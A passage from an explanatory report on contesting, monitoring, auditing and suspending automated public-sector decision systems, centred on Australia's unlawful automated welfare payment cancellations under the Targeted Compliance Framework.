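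No design removes the burden of appealing. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that barriers to contesting decisions are especially worrying because these systems often affect vulnerable groups. It cites research on online platforms, some of which offered no review, while many of the 230 users who appealed had difficulty doing so. Someone with advanced dementia is in a much worse position than a person who has lost a social media account. Jacobs needed her son and a legal aid firm to bring her case, and the three people in the later Arkansas case got their care back only after they sued or their lawyer contacted the department. Free legal help may therefore do more than a better form to help people appeal.

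Appeals also usually come after the harm. An agency can repay money, but it cannot provide three months of missed baths and meals after the fact. The Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI* argues that government and its suppliers, not the public, should be responsible for identifying and challenging harmful systems. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* argues, by contrast, that AI rules concentrate on preventing harm and do too little for people already harmed. Both are right, since some mistakes will get past any test.

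An agency can reduce the burden by treating a successful appeal as a report of a fault in the program. When one flatmate wins an appeal, staff should search for every refusal in which the program combined the incomes of unrelated adults, reopen those cases and pay what is owed. The other tenants would then get their money without working out what went wrong.

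## Monitoring, audit and the power to stop a system

When one flatmate wins an appeal, the city can reopen the other wrong refusals only if it can find them. For each application, it needs a record of whose incomes the program added together and which version of the rule it used. Monitoring, audits and decisions to suspend a system all depend on records like this, and an agency has to start keeping them before it knows what will go wrong.

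### What to record

English judges who review an official's decision mostly examine whether the official followed a proper process, which they can do without knowing how the official's mind works. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies the same approach to software. It calls a system reviewable if its records let someone check both a single decision and the whole process, from the first proposal to the latest audit.

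| Records of | What to keep | In the rent-allowance example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, legal basis, impact assessment, contract, choice of data, test results | The section of the law behind the income rule, and who approved its translation into code |
| Operation | Software versions, staff instructions and training, faults | The date an update changed how the program groups people at an address |
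| Each decision | Inputs, output, what the reviewer saw and did, what happened next | Both incomes, the refusal, whether the caseworker phoned, the appeal |
| Checks | Who examined the system, why, what they found, what the agency did about it | The re-check that found the flatmate error, and the list of reopened cases |

The records have to show what people did. If the manual requires a phone call and busy caseworkers skip it, an auditor who reads only the manual will conclude that the city checks every household. A log that covers the program but not the caseworkers' instructions could also mislead an auditor into blaming the code for a fault in the instructions.

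Cobbe and colleagues would keep records that are relevant to the likely reader, accurate, proportionate and understandable. If everything is recorded, auditors cannot find what they need, and a leak would expose people's private lives. The city, for example, could log the incomes and the rule in every case, but keep a full record of the caseworker's screen for only a small sample. Cobbe and colleagues also accept that records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them.

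### Measures to watch

The cheapest measure is the outcome rate, the share of each group that the system refuses, penalises or flags. The agency can calculate it without knowing which decisions were right. A gap between groups shows where to look for errors but does not prove one, since the groups' circumstances may differ. Re-checking a random sample of decisions to estimate the error rate gives better evidence but costs more. The agency also has to repeat the measurement, since a model can get worse as rents, jobs and households change, even if its code stays the same.

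A re-check also helps show whether a low override rate reflects accurate software or inattentive reviewers. Suppose the rent-allowance program handles 100,000 cases and reviewers override 1 per cent of its outputs. Staff then re-check a sample of the outputs as they stood before review and find 5 per cent of them wrong.

Wrong outputs = 5,000; overrides = 1,000

Largest share of errors corrected = 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20 per cent

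The reviewers corrected at most a fifth of the errors, and that many only if every override was right. If 300 of the overrides replaced a correct output with a wrong one, the reviewers corrected 700 errors, or 14 per cent, and 4,600 decisions were wrong after review. The calculation gives only the maximum share of errors corrected. Reviewers who overrode 5 per cent of outputs might have caught every error or none, depending on which cases they changed.

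The ceiling is also imprecise because the re-check used a sample of only 400. The true error rate could plausibly be between 2.9 and 7.1 per cent, so the maximum share of errors that reviewers could have corrected is between 14 and 35 per cent.

Supervisors can measure reviewers' accuracy more directly by planting errors in their normal workload. If supervisors plant 50 wrong outputs over a year and reviewers catch 30, the catch rate is 60 per cent, give or take 14 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots an absurd income may still miss a less obvious error. The agency should also plant some unusual but correct outputs, to learn how often reviewers wrongly change them.

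The city could also test the software with invented applicants whose correct results it already knows, running them through the live program after every update and every change in the law. Someone has to work out those results from the law itself, because results taken from the program's specification would repeat any mistake in it. An Australian department made this kind of mistake for more than two years.

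### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians on unemployment payments must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, and the Targeted Compliance Framework penalises those who repeatedly fail to do so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, the federal payments agency, applies the penalties. Contracted employment services firms, called providers, set most of the tasks and record most of the failures. People with enough failures enter a "penalty zone". A third failure there without a reasonable excuse led to cancellation of their payments, which cost them at least four weeks' income.

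The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces what went wrong to a one-word change in the law. Until April 2022, the law provided that an official "must" cut or cancel the payment in these circumstances. Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials then had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, even for someone with no good excuse. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might not deserve to lose a month's income.

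Nobody changed the software, and a Services Australia officer still decided in each case whether the person had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the software cancelled the payment immediately. An officer therefore took part in every cancellation but never considered the question that Parliament had added. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the two agencies unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people.

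The error began while officials were preparing the amendment. DEWR believed the new wording only described existing practice, so it planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the wording would do. Services Australia questioned the removal of "must" and said a meeting about the draft was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR repeated that processes would stay the same. Services Australia raised no further concerns, but had no record of how it had reached that view.

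DEWR and Services Australia both had quality checks, but none compared the software with the new law. DEWR tested whether the code followed its business rules, which still treated cancellation as automatic. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but they assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

DEWR's checks did find ordinary coding faults. In February 2024 they caught one that DEWR had introduced while fixing two earlier faults. It had wrongly given 99 penalties to 73 people. Checks like these can catch software that breaks its rules, but not the unlawful cancellations, because those followed the rules exactly.

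DEWR could have exposed the problem by counting the cases where an officer found no reasonable excuse but let the payment continue. There were none. A discretion that nobody has ever used is a strong sign that staff do not know about it or cannot use it. DEWR later reviewed the cancellations to identify people who would have kept their payments if officials had used the discretion. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation 651 times, or about two recommendations for every three people affected.

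The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) lists other warnings in the agencies' data:

- Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the penalty zone, and rejected 27 per cent of them.
- In three months of 2024, it assessed 3,820 people before they could enter the penalty zone, and found that 51 per cent were not capable of meeting the requirements their providers had set.
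- First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, but only 16 per cent of the people using the service. They were therefore roughly four and a half times as likely as other users to lose their payments this way.

The first two figures mainly reflect the quality of providers' decisions, so neither alone would have shown that discretion was missing. But any of the three would have justified a closer look at the cancellations, which averaged about 37 a month, few enough for one official to read every file.

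The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish how DEWR used the rejection rates. The department's database could not reliably show how many provider decisions people had challenged, or how complaints about providers had ended. DEWR described an app that raised alerts about providers, for example when penalties rose suddenly, but later admitted the app was unfinished. When DEWR had too little data to rate a provider on a measure, it gave a "moderate" rating, which means the provider meets expectations, so missing information produced a reassuring result, as it did with Canada's questionnaire.

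Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations in July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. If the cancellations continued at the average rate, about 350 of the 985 took place between the warning and the pause.

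The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not decide whether DEWR should have paused cancellations in September 2023, but found that the draft advice gave it enough reason to act. Pausing in September seems right. It would have cost the government a few weeks of payments to a few dozen people a month, and DEWR could have resumed cancellations if the lawyers had turned out to be wrong.

### Who can look in from outside

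| Auditor | Access | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Usually a legal right to an agency's records | None; it recommends and reports to parliament |
| Ombudsman | Usually a legal right to documents and answers | None; it recommends, and may publish a finding that an agency broke the law |
| Equality body | Varies by country; Estonia's audit used interviews and a questionnaire | Varies; Estonia's audit made recommendations |
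| Hired firm | Whatever the agency and the contract allow | None |

A national audit office can choose which systems to examine and can compare agencies. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. A review like this can find faults before anyone complains, though it covers only a few of the systems in use.

An ombudsman more often starts from harm that has already occurred and examines it in detail. In the Australian case, the office read emails between the agencies and watched recordings of officers investigating failures. The office still depends on agencies to be honest and prompt, as Robodebt showed. DEWR did not tell the Ombudsman about the unlawful cancellations until late November 2024, almost five months after pausing them.

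An agency can also accept an ombudsman's recommendation but be slow to act on it. In 2022 Parliament required the head of DEWR to set rules, known as the Digital Protections Framework, on fairness, transparency and bias in digital employment services. In August 2025 the Ombudsman recommended that the department finally do so, and it agreed. A year later it was still preparing to consult on the rules, according to DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026).

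Equality bodies know discrimination law but may lack the access or technical skill to test software. The *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias Within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (2024), from Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office, covers three of the country's more than 140 public-sector AI projects. One is OTT, a model that uses facts such as gender, education and health restrictions to predict how likely an unemployed person is to find work. Only the employment counsellor sees the prediction, and nobody has to tell the client that AI was used.

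The auditors learned that the unemployment fund had no tools for detecting bias in OTT. The fund had found no case of discrimination, which it attributed to a human making the final decision. But without a test, it would probably have found none even if the model were biased. The auditors could not tell either, because interviews only showed them what staff believed about the model, not how it treated women or people with health problems. For that, they would have needed the predictions and later employment records for each group. The auditors were also not fully independent, since the ministry that runs another of the audited systems, a network of government chatbots, was a partner in the project.

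Even so, the audit usefully established that nobody was checking. The Council of Europe study *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* suggests involving equality bodies earlier, when an agency is planning or buying a system. Equality bodies could then insist on access for auditors while the agency can still write it into the contract.

A hired firm can get the closest look at the technology. DEWR engaged the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024. DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* lists the firm's sources, including the system's architecture and logic, internal documents, and interviews with technical, policy and assurance staff. Although DEWR was paying it, Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. But the client decides when to call in a firm and what to ask, and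 DEWR engaged Deloitte more than a year after the lawyers' warning.

Hired auditors also need checking. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department has replaced Deloitte's final report twice since July 2025, the first time to correct references and footnotes.

Usually, none of these four can switch a system off. Data protection authorities in the EU can order an organisation to stop processing personal data, and Sweden's social insurance agency suspended its fraud model only after one intervened. Otherwise, the decision belongs to the agency, a minister, a legislature or a court.

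### Ways to stop a system

An agency can decide in advance what result will suspend a system, which removes the temptation to wait for one more opinion. Suppose the city considers a 2 per cent error rate among refusals acceptable. Every month, staff re-check 200 random refusals, and if they find nine or more wrong, the program can no longer refuse anyone. The table shows how often this would happen.

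| True error rate | Expected errors in 200 refusals | Chance of suspension each month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | About 2% |
| 5% | 10 | About 67% |
| 10% | 20 | More than 99% |

The city would suspend an acceptable program about once every four years and usually catch a bad one within a month or two. A lower threshold would catch faults sooner but cause more needless suspensions. The trigger should also cover events that no sample measures, such as a change in the law or a lawyer's written warning. Somebody other than the program's manager should do the re-check, because a manager who wants to keep the software could classify a ninth error as a difference of opinion. The US duty to stop non-compliant systems has the same weakness, because each agency judges its own compliance.

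A sunset clause sets an end date for a system. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* proposes that public bodies evaluate a system after about three years and consider abolishing it if the results disappoint. A stricter version would end the agency's authority to use the system unless a council or parliament renewed it, so supporters would have to show that it works. Sunset clauses suit systems that never deliver the promised savings but cause no scandal. They are too slow for sudden faults. The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018, so a three-year review would have come about nine months before the law changed.

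Courts can stop a system that a government wants to keep. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague declared that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding force. Dutch authorities had used SyRI to combine data from many agencies and identify people at higher risk of committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. The state would not disclose the risk model. The court held that the legislation violated the European Convention on Human Rights because it was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into people's private lives.

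The campaigners who challenged SyRI in court did not have to prove that it had wrongly flagged anyone. This matters because outsiders can rarely prove errors in a model they cannot see. Under the court's reasoning, secrecy weakened the state's defence. But the ruling came some six years after the legislation took effect and covered only SyRI. Rotterdam kept ranking welfare recipients with its own model until 2021.

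A minister or senior official can act fastest, without proof or a hearing. Amsterdam's alderman ended Smart Check this way, and the head of DEWR paused the cancellations. But such a person may not know about the problem or may have reasons to delay, as the ten months at DEWR show.

### Making a pause hold

Software can keep running after officials order it to stop. After DEWR's first pause, the system automatically cancelled payments for another 45 people under a related rule for those who fail to get back in touch with their provider. The agencies were still holding back cancellations by hand in late 2025. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* lists stronger checks on whether the pauses were being upheld. The order to stop also needs to cover letters, since in February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia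 was still warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

A pause may also leave the rest of a system running. *Vague and incoherent*, an account by the advocacy group Antipoverty Centre that cites DEWR data, reports that providers issued 618,000 notices of payment suspension in one quarter of 2025, up from 504,000 in the previous quarter. A suspension can end without loss if the person has a good excuse, but until then someone already below the poverty line has no income. For people in the penalty zone, the suspension starts immediately, before anyone has heard their excuse. The 27 per cent rejection rate suggests that many of these suspensions are unjustified.

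Restarting a system needs as much care as launching one. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* records that two paused elements of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks. According to People Matters, the department's head had made the restart depend on assurance work and system tests. The conditions were sensible, but the department that missed the original error also decided whether it had met them. Approval by an outside body would have been a better safeguard.

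### Backlogs and fallback staff

How hard it is to stop a system depends on what happens to people while it is off. When DEWR paused cancellations, people kept their payments and no queue formed. If a city switches off software that grants benefits, new applicants get nothing until someone reviews their file.

Suppose the rent-allowance program handles 1,000 applications a week, a caseworker can decide 40 by hand, and the city has ten caseworkers free. If the city stops the program, the caseworkers can decide 400 applications a week, so the queue grows by 600. After eight weeks, 4,800 households are waiting. Even if the city then switches the program back on and keeps all ten caseworkers on the old files, clearing the backlog will take another 12 weeks. A manager who foresees this will be reluctant to stop the program, however bad the re-check results are.

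A narrower suspension is much easier. If the program refuses a fifth of applications, the city can let it keep granting the rest and send only the 200 weekly refusals to caseworkers, which five people can handle. The city will pay some allowances by mistake, but no household will lose rent money because of the fault. This would not work if the program also granted large sums to people who clearly did not qualify, so the re-check should include grants.

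Correcting past decisions adds to the work. By 1 December 2025, DEWR and Services Australia had repaid 604 people A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of unemployment payments. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim, sometimes with evidence more than three years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this unfair because the agencies had made the error and then delayed correcting it. An agency that logs each decision properly can work out most of what it owes without asking the victims for proof.

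Human decision-makers also cost money, which the agency may have saved by automating. The Australian government set aside A$44 million in late 2025 to fix the framework's known faults and related processes, and most of it will go towards human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Even with the money, an agency that has let its experienced staff go cannot replace them quickly. Amsterdam could drop Smart Check partly because its caseworkers still knew how to screen applications.

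An agency can maintain this ability by having staff decide a small random share of cases by hand, without seeing the software's output. In the rent-allowance example, 2 per cent would be 20 applications a week, or half of one caseworker's time. Comparing their decisions with the program's would also give the city about 1,000 re-checked cases a year, enough to measure an error rate of 5 per cent to within about 1.4 percentage points.
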